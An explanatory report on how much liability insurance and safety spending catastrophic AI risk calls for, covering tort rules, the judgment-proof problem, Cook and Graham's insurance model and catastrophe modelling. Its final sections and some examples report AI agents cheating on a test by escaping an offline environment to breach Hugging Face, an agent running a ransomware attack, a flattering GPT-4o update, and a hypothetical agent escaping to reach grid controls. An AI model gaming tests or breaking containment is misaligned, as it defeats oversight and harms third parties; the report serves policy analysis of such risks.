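# How much liability coverage and safety spending catastrophic AI risk calls for

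## Which amounts have to be set, and why are they different?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their systems write software, operate other programs and increasingly act with little human supervision. When one of these systems injures someone or damages property, a court may order the developer to pay. Companies usually prepare for such orders by buying liability insurance, under which an insurer agrees to pay part of what they owe in exchange for a regular fee. Shavell (2004) notes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that drivers, carriers of hazardous waste, builders and banks often have to show a minimum of assets or insurance before they may operate.

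It is hard to say how high such a minimum should be for an AI developer, because the worst losses experts describe exceed what the developers are worth. Insurers call a loss a catastrophe once it reaches roughly hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call losses above $50 billion "societal-scale", such as those from an AI-enabled bioterrorist attack, and expect private insurers to cover virtually none of them. (Trout works for a company that sells into the AI insurance market, so he may have a commercial interest in what he says insurers could achieve.) If nobody sells a policy large enough to cover the worst case, someone has to choose a smaller amount, and the right amount depends on what it is for.

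### Four sums that are easy to confuse

Suppose an AI agent that runs a city's water treatment makes an error and thousands of residents fall ill. The harm is everything the residents lose, say $10 billion. Money can replace the financial losses, such as wages, medical bills and ruined equipment, but not the non-financial losses, such as health or life. Damages are the sum a court orders the developer to pay, say $6 billion. Coverage is the sum the developer's insurer has agreed to pay, say $50 million. Safety spending is what the developer spent beforehand on testing, monitoring and safeguards that make such errors less likely.

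Suppose the developer has $2 billion of payable assets, meaning the amount it could actually pay claimants, not counting insurance. The residents then collect $2.05 billion, about a third of the award and a fifth of the harm. The figures are invented, but the gaps between them have real causes.

The gap between harm and damages comes from the law. The residents are third parties who neither built nor bought the system, but they can still sue. Even without a contract, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, according to an article in Lawfare. To win a negligence claim in US courts, the residents must prove that the developer left out a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken, and that this precaution would have prevented the injury (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024, *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*). Some injuries also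 count for less than others, because the duty is widest for bodily harm and property damage. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should extend it to some of the economic and emotional injuries that AI models cause. Awards can also exceed the harm when a court adds punitive damages.

A company can even lower the damages it owes without reducing the harm, or while making it worse. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cyber insurers that supplied lawyers after a breach. The lawyers kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company, because a written finding could become evidence of negligence. This reduced the company's legal risk, but the company learned less about how to prevent another breach.

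### Negligence and strict liability

Whether the developer owes anything depends on the rule the court applies. Under negligence, the developer pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist because she was texting has to pay, but she wouldn't if she had been driving carefully. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of rubble from a dynamite blast that strikes a passer-by.

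Shavell (2005) writes in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence is the ordinary rule and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities. US courts would currently judge most AI accidents under negligence or product liability, which holds commercial sellers responsible for defective products. Weil and colleagues point out that product liability may not cover AI models that developers give away, and that it works much like negligence for design defects. They recommend strict liability for some AI harms.

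### How a liability policy works

The developer pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer promises to pay claims against the developer up to a policy limit. The limit normally applies to all claims in the year combined, and there may be lower limits for single claims or for particular kinds of event. The developer pays the first part of each loss itself, either as a deductible or as a self-insured retention, under which it also handles and defends small claims on its own. Exclusions are losses that the insurer will not pay for at all.

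If a policy has a $50 million limit above a $5 million retention and a court awards claimants $80 million, the developer pays the first $5 million, the insurer pays the next $50 million, and the developer owes the remaining $25 million. The claimants lose whatever part of that the developer cannot pay. If the policy excludes the accident, the insurer pays nothing and the claimants depend on the developer for the full $80 million.

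First-party insurance, such as health or fire insurance, covers the policyholder's own losses, while liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to others. If an AI agent deletes its developer's database, the developer claims on its first-party policy. If the agent deletes a hospital's records and the hospital sues, the developer claims on its liability policy. A family buying fire insurance chooses a limit with its own house in mind, but a developer buying liability insurance chooses a limit on money that goes to strangers, who have no say in the choice.

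### Expected loss and the judgment-proof problem

Safety spending has to be set differently from liability coverage, because it changes the chance of an accident instead of paying for one. The amount is usually judged against the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of a $100 million accident, for example, is an expected loss of $1 million. In Shavell's notation, a developer spends *x* on safety, the probability of an accident is then *p(x)*, and the harm if one happens is *h*. The best amount for society is the *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the total of safety spending and expected harm. Beyond that point, another dollar spent on safety prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

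In this invented case, an accident would do $100 million of harm. All sums are in millions of dollars, and the last column assumes strict liability and no insurance.

| Safety spending | Chance of accident | Spending plus expected harm | Spending plus expected payment, if the developer has only $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 2.2 |

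Society does best if the developer spends $1 million. A developer that could pay the full $100 million would also spend $1 million, because under strict liability it bears the costs in the third column. A developer with $40 million cannot lose more than that, so it does best by spending nothing.

Such a developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages it could owe. Shavell (1986) analyzed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An electric utility with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and run it with too little care, because the utility can lose at most $100 million. The problem is milder under negligence, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing after an accident. In the table, reasonable care costs the developer $1 million and carelessness costs it $1.2 million, so it takes care.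 That result depends on a court knowing what reasonable care is, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

The same ceiling on losses reduces the incentive to buy insurance. Shavell's example is a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. If he insures the full amount, 70% of his premium covers losses he would never have had to pay himself, so he may reasonably buy less coverage or none. The amount of coverage developers choose is therefore a poor measure of the harm they could cause.

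More coverage also creates moral hazard, which is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. If an insurer cannot tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators, the insured utility has less reason to train them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, ties the size of the problem mainly to the policy limit, because the more the insurer covers, the less the policyholder has at stake. Insurers try to limit moral hazard with deductibles, inspections and premiums that fall when the policyholder takes precautions.

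Expected loss can also understate how much money an insurer must hold. A business that loses $1 million in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining one has an expected loss of about $11 million a year, and the single bad year accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. Such losses are called heavy-tailed because rare, very large events make up much of the expected total. An insurer covering that business has to hold far more than $11 million in capital, which raises premiums and uses up insurance capacity, the amount of a given risk that insurers and their backers are able and willing to cover. Trout and colleagues warn that with heavy enough tails, selling more policies stops helping, because each one adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

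### Money needed, or value lost

There are two broad ways to set these amounts. The needs-based approach uses the money people will need after a loss, such as medical costs, support for dependants and repairs. The full-value approach uses the whole loss, including what lives, health and other irreplaceable things are worth to the people who have them.

The two amounts can differ enormously for the same accident. If the contaminated water kills a retired man with no dependants, the money anyone needs afterwards covers a hospital bill and a funeral, but not the loss of his life. Economists put a figure on such a loss using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the figure is $10 million.

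Insurance can only move money to people after an accident, whereas safety spending can prevent deaths. The smaller, needs-based figure may therefore be right for insurance, and the larger, full-value figure for safety spending. Using the smaller figure for insurance is not necessarily lenient on developers. The economic argument for using two figures needs care, and it does not settle what a court should award.

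A needs-based amount also stays undefined until someone specifies whose needs count. In the earlier example, the developer has $2 billion of payable assets and faces $6 billion of damages. Its shareholders can lose at most the company. Full coverage would save it, but two-thirds of the premium would pay for losses that would never reach them, so they may well settle for a policy that covers ordinary lawsuits and legal fees. The residents' bills are the same whatever the developer is worth. If medical care and lost support come to $3 billion, the residents need that amount, and a policy that suits the shareholders may leave them far short. Victims, their own insurers, or the public would then bear the shortfall. Trout and colleagues call government the de facto insurer of last resort.

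Lawmakers have usually based compulsory insurance minimums on victims' needs, as they do with car insurance. Nearly every US state requires car owners to insure against harm to others, so that an injured stranger can collect, but drivers can generally choose whether to insure against their own injuries. Shavell gives such minimums a second purpose, which is to improve decisions about whether to take a risk and how carefully, because people decide better when they stand to lose more. An amount chosen to cover hospital bills will not necessarily be the amount that most improves those decisions.

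### Why AI makes the amounts harder to set

Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never dealt with the developer. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, contrasts this with household appliances, where the buyer is usually the person who would get the electric shock and so demands a safe product. An AI model that attacks an unrelated company's computers may not harm its own user, so customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent such attacks. Weil cites the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's systems. Weakened safeguards and failed containment led to the breach, and he expects the same failures to cause the worst accidents. Because customers put little pressure on developers to prevent these harms, safety depends more on liability, which works poorly once damages exceed what the developer can pay.

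Insurers also have little loss history for AI agents, whereas they can price house fires from decades of claims. The history they do have ages quickly, because the length of task an agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, as Trout and colleagues report. They compared an index of incidents with an index of usage and found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent from 2023 to 2025, but they concede that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions. Over a slightly longer period, the worst cases became more serious, from a chatbot that invented an airline refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. Expected losses could therefore rise even as incidents per unit of use fall.

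The lack of a loss history is a weaker objection than it sounds. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches before any satellite had a loss record, and Trout adds that engineers can stress-test a live AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant. But testing is best at revealing failures that testers can provoke, and these may not include a catastrophe.

Finally, one flaw can produce thousands of claims at once. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer with many policies can predict its total claims for the year. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to figures cited by Trout and colleagues, and a fault in one model can reach every product built on it. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found that it flattered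 them and could reinforce delusions. The large providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on them keep a rival's model as a backup, which limits the damage. Insurers have so far not relied on these protections, and they exclude large outages at model providers and keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

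## Why can the right amount of insurance be less than the value of what is lost?

The same sum of money does more good after some losses than after others. If a family's house burns down, a payment equal to its price lets them buy another and puts them roughly back where they were, but no purchase can replace a child who dies. In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Cook and Graham (1977) found that a rational person would usually insure something irreplaceable for less than it is worth to her, and that the coverage she chooses understates what she would pay to prevent the loss.

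### Two prices for something irreplaceable

Cook and Graham call a thing irreplaceable if its owner cannot buy an equivalent, or would not buy one at the going price. Health, the life of a spouse and family snapshots are all irreplaceable. Something on sale in a shop can be too. They describe a woman who inherits a diamond brooch that she could sell for $200 and that would cost $500 to buy. It is probably worth between $200 and $500 to her, so if a thief took it and she received $500, she would keep the cash rather than buy another brooch.

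In their model, the owner either keeps the thing or loses it. Utility is a number that measures how well off she is. It is *K(W)* if she has wealth *W* and the thing, and *L(W)* if she has the same wealth without the thing. More wealth raises both, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. At any level of wealth, she is better off with the thing than without it.

There are then two ways to price it. The most she would pay to keep it, which Cook and Graham call the ransom, is the sum *R* for which *K(W − R) = L(W)*. Paying *R* leaves her as well off as if she had lost the thing and kept her money. The compensation is the least that would make up for losing it, which is the sum *C* for which *L(W + C) = K(W)*.

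An invented case shows how far the right amount of insurance can be from the value of what is lost. Sums without a dollar sign are in thousands of dollars. A woman has wealth of 100 and may lose the sight in one eye. Her utility is the square root of her wealth, plus 5 if she keeps her sight, so it is 10 + 5 = 15 with her sight and 10 without it. Ignoring medical bills for now, she would pay up to 75 to keep her sight, because √25 + 5 = 10. If she lost it, she would need another 125 to be as well off as before, because √225 = 15.

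The two figures differ, though they describe the same woman and the same eye, because she can pay only out of the 100 she has and because each thousand matters less to her the more she has. It therefore takes more to compensate her for losing the eye than she would pay to keep it. If she had 400, she would pay up to 175. Cook and Graham call a thing "normal" if its owner would pay more to keep it as she grows richer. They thought most irreplaceable things were normal for most people and could not think of a clear exception.

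### How much coverage she buys

Losing the sight in that eye would also cost the woman 40 in medical bills and lost earnings, leaving her with 60. The chance of this is 1 in 1,000. An insurer offers coverage at a fair premium, meaning one equal to the expected payout, so each $1,000 of coverage costs her $1.

She gains from buying more coverage as long as an extra dollar would add more to her utility after the accident than it would if no accident happened. This added utility is the marginal utility of money. Let *W₀* be her wealth if she keeps her sight and *W₁* her wealth if she loses it, both after premiums and payouts. With fair insurance, the best coverage makes the marginal utility of money the same in both situations, so *L′(W₁) = K′(W₀)*.

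Another thousand dollars would add about 0.065 to her utility if she had only $60,000 after the accident, but 0.05 if she had $100,000 and no accident. So she buys insurance, giving up a little money when she is well to have much more if she is hurt. With $40,000 of coverage, she has $100,000 less a $40 premium either way. Another thousand dollars is then worth 0.05 to her in both situations, so she buys no more coverage.

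The accident would still leave her 5 units of utility worse off. Making up for that too would take another $125,000 of coverage, at a fair premium of $125. In return she would get a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5 more units, which she values at about $100. The extra coverage is therefore worth less to her than it costs, even though the insurer makes no profit.

If the eye were instead a machine that she could and would replace for $125,000, losing it would be a purely financial loss, and she would insure it in full. The ransom, compensation and market price would then all be $125,000.

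### What prevention is worth to her

Suppose a safety device would remove the 1-in-1,000 risk altogether. It would save her the $40 premium and spare her a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5 units of utility, which is worth another $100 to her. She would pay up to about $140 for the device. A thousand women like her would together pay about $140,000 to prevent one expected injury, although each holds a policy that would pay out only $40,000. The value of a statistical life is calculated the same way.

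The general formula in Cook and Graham's paper, for a small change in the probability, is

*V = W₁ − W₀ + [K(W₀) − L(W₁)] / K′(W₀)*

The first part, *W₁ − W₀*, is how much more money she has arranged to have after the loss than with no loss. The second part is the drop in utility that remains despite the insurance, converted into dollars at the current marginal utility of money. For the woman in the example, *V* is 0 + 5/0.05, or 100. The financial loss of 40 is added to *V* because preventing the accident saves that too.

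Cook and Graham prove that for a normal thing *V* lies between the ransom and the compensation, as 100 does here between 75 and 125. The ransom would take three-quarters of her wealth, making each dollar worth much more to her than it is today, while the compensation would more than double her wealth and make each dollar worth much less. Paying $100 to avoid a small risk hardly changes her wealth.

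| Amount | What it measures | Thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Money she wants to receive after the loss, at a fair premium | 40 |
| Ransom | Most she would pay to be certain of keeping her sight, apart from bills and earnings | 75 |
| *V* | Value of preventing the non-financial loss, per expected loss | 100 |
| Compensation | Least that would make up for the non-financial loss | 125 |
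| Value of prevention | Value of preventing the whole loss, per expected loss | 140 |

For this woman, the needs-based approach gives 40 and the full-value approach gives 140. She would choose 40 for her insurance policy and 140 for her safety budget, without contradicting herself.

### When the loss changes how useful money is

Coverage comes to exactly 40 because the example assumes, for simplicity, that sight adds the same 5 units whether the woman is rich or poor, so losing it does not change how useful an extra dollar is to her. Real injuries may well change that. *The First-Party Insurance Externality* (Hanson and Logue, 1990) uses a case from the legal scholar Alan Schwartz, in which a business executive who runs for pleasure loses a foot. Money becomes more useful to him if he takes up travel and concerts instead, but it may become less useful if he takes up reading.

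The table below shows three possible sets of preferences for the woman. In each, with wealth of 100, her utility is 15 with her sight and 10 without it, and the financial loss is 40. The last two columns are in thousands of dollars and assume fair premiums and a very small risk.

| After the loss, a dollar is | Utility with sight | Utility without | Coverage she wants | Value of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
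| less useful | 1.5√W | √W | −16 | 96 |
| as useful as before | √W + 5 | √W | 40 | 140 |
| more useful | √W + 5 | 1.2√W − 2 | 84 | 136 |

Negative coverage means she would rather bet on staying well. She would give up money after an accident, when she could enjoy it less, to have more if no accident happens. An annuity is this kind of bet, because it pays an income only while the buyer lives. Cook and Graham also give the example of a sports fan, who would ordinarily bet against his own team so that he wins some money if it loses. But he may bet on his team if he would enjoy the money much more after a win.

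The coverage she wants is positive in some rows and negative in others, while the value of prevention stays between 96 and 140 and exceeds the coverage in every row. Prevention is worth more than the coverage for any normal irreplaceable thing in the model, because the coverage people choose beyond their financial loss is always smaller than the ransom, and the ransom is smaller than *V*. Estimating the value of safety from insurance purchases would therefore give too low a figure, and the size of the error depends on preferences that insurers and lawmakers can't easily observe.

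### How people size life insurance

A breadwinner's death is the best-known case of a loss that is only partly financial. According to Cook and Graham, a household would insure each member for the money that person brings in, minus what he or she costs, plus funeral expenses, and would add nothing for grief. A dependent child costs more than he or she brings in, so the model implies negative coverage.

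The insurance industry's methods also count only money. Kotlikoff's *Want to Get Life Insurance Wrong?* lists five. The crudest multiplies the buyer's income by ten. Another adds up debts, income to replace, the mortgage and the cost of the children's education. Capital needs analysis estimates what the survivors will have to spend, often as the household's current monthly spending or 70 to 80 percent of its gross income, and calculates the sum that would pay for it.

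The "human life value" method calculates lost earnings, so it does not belong to the full-value approach despite its name. It converts the income a person would have earned into a present value, the sum that would produce the same income if invested today. For a parent who would have earned $60,000 a year for another 20 years, at an interest rate of 3 percent, the result is about $890,000. For a retired man with no earnings, it is zero, however much he would pay for a safer car or a better surgeon. The result can differ from the value of a statistical life by a factor of ten or more, so the size of a policy based on this method is a poor guide to how much anyone should spend to keep the insured person alive.

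Kotlikoff, an economist, rejects all five methods. He would have a household buy enough insurance for the survivors to live as well as they would have if nobody had died early. His standard is also purely financial, and it can require a lot of coverage. For a 50-year-old man who earns $100,000 and has a lower-earning wife and three children, his software recommends about $2.1 million of coverage now and $2.5 million in 2035. Part of that coverage replaces an inheritance that the man will receive only if he lives to 70. Kotlikoff sells the software, so he has an interest in finding fault with other methods. Still, his comparison shows how loosely need is defined. He gave the same family's details to four AI chatbots, which all used capital needs analysis but recommended amounts from $1.3 million to $3.8 million. Even when it is clear whose needs count, someone has to decide which standard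 of living to protect and for how long.

### What the model assumes

Cook and Graham assume fair premiums, which equal the expected payout. Real insurers charge more because they also have to cover their expenses and earn a return. If the insurer in the example charged 20 percent above the fair premium, the woman would want coverage of only about 9 instead of 40. At about 30 percent above, she would buy none. The value of prevention would rise only slightly, from 140 to about 145. A buyer may therefore choose low coverage because the policy is expensive, however much she fears the loss.

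They also assume that the probability of loss is fixed and that everyone can observe it at no cost. These assumptions rule out moral hazard, which would lead an insurer to offer less coverage than the model implies.

The value of prevention in the model also depends on fair insurance being available. Cook and Graham take an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a town without fire insurance finds it worth paying $12,000 a year for a fire engine that prevents one $10,000 fire a year. The residents will pay the extra $2,000 to avoid the risk that one of them bears the whole loss. If they pooled the risk, the engine would be worth only $10,000. So where insurance is missing, some of what people pay for safety is a substitute for insurance.

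Insurers can charge fair premiums only if a large group of them can absorb the losses without becoming poorer as a group. Many separate eye injuries meet that condition, but thousands of claims from one faulty AI model might not.

Finally, the person who chooses the policy in this model also pays for it and collects on it. Cook and Graham went on to argue that it is inefficient for courts to award full compensation for injury and death, but that is harder to defend when the victims are strangers to the company that harmed them.

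### Do people want insurance for losses that money cannot replace?

The figure of 40 also rests on a claim about what people want, which several legal scholars thought insurance markets had confirmed. Avraham (2005) recounts in *Should Pain-and-Suffering Damages be Abolished from Tort Law?* that George Priest, Alan Schwartz and Robert Cooter argued that consumers show no demand for insurance against non-financial loss. Their favorite evidence was that parents seldom insure their children's lives. Some scholars went further, arguing that courts should not award damages for losses that a rational person would have left uninsured. Feldman (1997) calls this the insurance theory and argues against it in *Harm and Money*.

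Croley and Hanson (1995), in *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Accidents*, reply that the lack of a market in insurance for nonpecuniary losses, such as pain and grief, is weak evidence that people don't want it. Rational people might well want it, they argue, but several obstacles keep insurers from selling it. Pain is hard to verify, so an insurer cannot easily tell a genuine claim from an exaggerated one. Buyers would have to imagine many possible injuries in advance and decide how much money they would want after each. There is also a strong social norm against profiting from a child's death. Avraham illustrates it by imagining a neighbor who asks a bereaved parent who has just received a million dollars whether he is really sad.

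Croley and Hanson also find some demand despite these obstacles. Accident policies pay a fixed sum for death or the loss of a limb, regardless of the bills. Since health and life insurance usually cover the financial losses already, Croley and Hanson regard these policies as insurance for the nonfinancial loss. They also report that 14 percent of ordinary life insurance policies were on children under fifteen, with an average benefit of $22,000. The children's policies are weak evidence, because a benefit of that size would pay for a funeral and some time off work. Avraham himself also notes that parents may buy a policy early to make sure the child can get more insurance later.

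The accident policies are better evidence, but people have drawn opposite conclusions from them. The economist Patricia Danzon found that 57 percent of the US labor force had accident insurance, but that it made up less than 1 percent of spending on health benefits. She concluded that people want little of it. Avraham answers that Americans had less reason to buy it because they could already sue for pain and suffering when someone else was to blame. He is probably right that low sales do not prove low demand. But the obstacles that Croley and Hanson describe would keep sales low whether demand was large or small, so their argument shows only that sales figures cannot settle the matter.

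Kip Viscusi and William Evans studied the question more directly, through surveys. They asked chemical workers how much more pay they would want for handling particular hazardous substances, and shoppers what they would pay for safer household chemicals. They concluded that an extra dollar becomes less useful to people after a serious injury and more useful after a minor one. If so, people would want no insurance for the non-financial harm from serious injuries. Avraham doubts that the studies separate serious injuries from minor ones. One substance that Viscusi and Evans treated as only an eye irritant is a riot-control agent that can permanently damage the cornea and has killed people.

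Part of the dispute may be about words. Viscusi (1996), in *Pain and Suffering*, points out that the most important consequences of an accident are often not financial. But in a passage that Avraham quotes, he also suggests that much of his disagreement with Croley and Hanson is semantic. Economists count a special car or a paid carer as a financial loss and would insure it in full, while many lawyers put the same expense under pain and suffering. If people who say they want pain-and-suffering insurance are thinking of expenses such as a wheelchair ramp, they want the coverage that Cook and Graham's model predicts.

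Avraham tested this in the first of two experiments, which asked 120 University of Michigan students to imagine buying products, such as a saw and a set of car tires, that might injure them. He told them the probability of injury and the average loss, and said they could get no other compensation. They then stated how much they would pay for insurance against the financial loss and, separately, against pain and suffering. About 90 percent bought both policies or neither, and more than 60 percent offered the same sum for each. Those who treated the two differently mostly offered more for the financial coverage.

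In the second experiment, with 121 law students at Northwestern University, Avraham randomly varied which of two policies covered rehabilitation costs. Students were somewhat more willing to buy pain-and-suffering coverage when it excluded those costs, which suggests that they did not want it mainly to cover rehabilitation. Between 52 and 79 percent of the students bought the coverage, depending on the product.

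These results count against the claim that nobody wants insurance for non-financial loss, but they are a poor guide to how much people want. The students paid far more than the expected loss, and their offers rose with the price of the product, as if they were adding a surcharge that seemed reasonable. Most also wanted pain-and-suffering coverage for tires that might leave them in a coma, when money would be of almost no use to them. The model requires buyers to consider what the money would do for them later. The students may not have done this, or they may have been thinking of their families. Avraham concedes that offering the two policies side by side may have encouraged people to treat them alike. He does not estimate total demand and claims only that the results favor some pain-and-suffering damages over none.

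Avraham criticizes surveys in which people offered more for prevention than for insurance, as Cook and Graham's model predicts. In one survey, people could pay for a car safety package that halved a child's risk of a crippling accident, or for a policy that paid out after such an accident on top of medical expenses. The package would have prevented both financial and non-financial losses, while the policy covered only the non-financial part, so people had an obvious reason to offer more for the package. Avraham adds that sensible people pay for worthwhile prevention before they insure, even when a loss is purely financial. Neither criticism shows that prevention is worth no more than coverage, but the surveys can't be used to measure the difference.

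Hanson and Logue treat how non-financial losses affect the usefulness of money as an open question, and the later surveys do not settle it. If Croley and Hanson are right, the woman in the example would resemble the case in the last row of the earlier table, where a dollar is more useful after the injury. She would want coverage of 84 instead of 40, which is still less than the 136 at which she would value prevention in either case.

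## How large could the losses be, and how are they valued?

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much it would cost, whereas the woman in the last example knew both her chance of losing the sight in one eye and what the injury would cost her. Estimates for AI have to come from scenarios, models of how an accident would unfold, expert judgment and the cost of past disasters. These sources all leave a wide range of estimates, and the total depends heavily on the value assigned to each death.

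### Estimating a loss that has not happened

Insurers already have this problem with hurricanes and earthquakes, because the worst ones are too rare to show up in claims records. They rely on catastrophe models, which have five parts according to Saleh's *Catastrophe modeling for a resilient future*. The event set is a library of historical and simulated disasters. The hazard part gives the probability and strength of the wind, water or fire. The exposure part identifies the buildings that could be hit, and the vulnerability part estimates how much damage they would suffer. A financial module converts that damage into monetary losses.

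Modelers estimate catastrophe losses by simulating tens of thousands of years. Verisk, a catastrophe modeling company, estimates that insured losses from natural catastrophes worldwide average $171 billion a year (Carrier Management, 2026). In its model, losses have a 1 percent chance of reaching at least $477 billion in a given year and a 1-in-250 chance of reaching at least $606 billion. According to Verisk's *Modeling insured catastrophe losses*, most simulated years fall below the average and a few far exceed it. A run of quiet years is therefore normal even when the average is high.

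For AI, most of the parts are missing. There is no long catalogue of past events, and insurers can't see the exposure. An external scan can show that a company uses a particular AI model, but not what for.

One way around this is to start with a scenario. *Cyber catastrophe modeling for DyGIST* (Lister, Lawrence and Ali) describes how the modeling firm Moody's prepared for a stress test that the UK insurance regulator planned for May 2026. Once the regulator announced a scenario, such as a cloud outage, Moody's analysts would pick the most similar events from their catalogue of simulated cyber events, and insurers would run those events against their own policies. This is quick, but it only works if the catalogue contains a similar event.

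A causal model instead breaks a scenario into steps and gives each one a probability. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI agent gets out of its developer's network in a given year, a 5 percent chance that an escaped agent reaches the controls of a power grid, and a 10 percent chance that it then causes a long blackout before anyone stops it. Multiplying the three gives 0.1 percent a year. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be from about 0.004 to 2.7 percent. A real model would also need a lot of guesswork, but people can argue about each step separately, and engineers can test some of them.

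Experts can estimate probabilities that nobody can measure, but they disagree widely. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25 percent or more. These estimates are hard to turn into a premium because an insurer needs a probability for each year, including for disasters far smaller than extinction, and Friedman mentions no time period.

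The people who make or buy loss estimates may also prefer a high or low figure. One modeler told the Financial Times that insurers generally buy the model with the lower loss estimate because it lets them sell more policies, according to The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*. Companies that specialize in AI insurance have the opposite interest, since large figures make their product look necessary. They put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story that does not explain how they arrived at those figures.

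### What insurers' modelers have published on AI

CyberCube, which builds cyber-risk models for insurers, published a framework for AI losses around the start of September 2026. In it, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort the losses into six families:

- legal exposure from the way a model is built, such as copyright claims
- wrong information that a person then acts on
- wrong decisions that the AI system carries out itself
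- physical harm
- the use of AI to exploit people or machines
- failures in the AI supply chain, such as an outage or a compromised model

The real cases cited are small by the standards of catastrophe insurance. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25.6 million when scammers used AI to impersonate its executives on a video call. A jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver was using its driver-assistance software. The largest sum, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books, did not involve an accident.

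Only some of the families could plausibly produce a disaster. Physical harm, which includes harm from misdirected infrastructure and biological agents, could kill many people. A supply-chain failure could affect every user of a model at once, though much of the damage would probably be lost business.

Like Trout and colleagues, Laux and colleagues assume that many businesses depend on a few models. They think simultaneous claims are most likely to come from the layers of the supply chain closest to customers. They also expect insurers to treat AI as they treated cyber risk between 2018 and 2020, excluding it from some policies and explicitly covering it in others.

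They give no probabilities or modeled losses. They set the six families against eleven types of policy in a grid and leave every square blank for insurers to fill in. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, calls the grid the most useful page, because the answers differ with each insurer's wording and appetite for risk. That may be good advice for an insurer, but it gives lawmakers no number to use in setting a minimum amount of coverage.

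One study of ordinary cyber catastrophes put the insured loss at $14.6 billion in a 1-in-100 year and just over $16 billion in a 1-in-200 year (Claims Journal, *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk*, 2019). The likeliest scenario was the theft of data from a major email provider. Insured losses can't exceed the coverage that insurers have sold, so these figures are a poor measure of the total harm, and the study predates today's AI agents. Still, cyber models may be a reasonable place to start for some AI risks. In October 2026 the G7 finance ministers approved exercises that simulate AI cyberattacks on banks, and Sellers (2026) points out in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that the scenarios look much like the ones insurers have modeled for years. Cyber models are a much weaker guide to accidents that kill people.

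### Past disasters as reference points

Friedman compares a possible AI catastrophe to Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and to COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He argues that an AI system could help someone attack infrastructure on a larger scale than Katrina or release a virus worse than the coronavirus. These comparisons show that losses of this size can happen, but not how likely AI is to cause them.

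| Disaster or estimate | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | about $125 billion | "damages", with no breakdown by Friedman |
| COVID-19 in the United States | about $16 trillion | "cost to the U.S.", with no breakdown by Friedman |
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | $41 billion | insured losses only |
| Natural disasters worldwide, 2025 | $260 billion | economic losses, of which $127 billion was insured |
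| Natural catastrophes worldwide, 1-in-100 year | $477 billion | insured losses, from Verisk's model |
| Cyber catastrophes, 1-in-100 year | $14.6 billion | insured losses, from the 2019 study |

An estimate of a disaster's losses can depend more on which losses it counts than on the size of the disaster. A pandemic that killed a million Americans would cause about $14 trillion in losses from the deaths alone, at the value US agencies now use for preventing a death. An estimate that leaves out the value of lives could therefore be a small fraction of one that includes it. Comparing Katrina's $125 billion with the $16 trillion for COVID-19 requires first checking whether both include deaths, lost output and long-term illness.

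Estimates differ even for disasters that have already happened. The table's 2025 figures, including those for the Los Angeles fires, come from PreventionWeb's *2026 Climate and catastrophe insight* (2026), which puts that year's damage from natural disasters at $260 billion. The reinsurer Swiss Re put it at $220 billion, of which $107 billion was insured, as The Decoder reports. By either estimate, insurance covered only about half of the damage.

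### Small damages from the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a new model in an environment with no internet connection. According to Laux and colleagues, AI agents looking for a way to cheat on the test used previously unknown software flaws to reach other OpenAI computers, found one with internet access and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic has admitted to similar incidents with several of its models. Also in July, an AI agent carried out a whole ransomware attack, from the break-in to the demand for payment, which Laux and colleagues call the first documented case of its kind. The Hindustan Times article also mentions an agent that submitted fake tips about unsolved murders.

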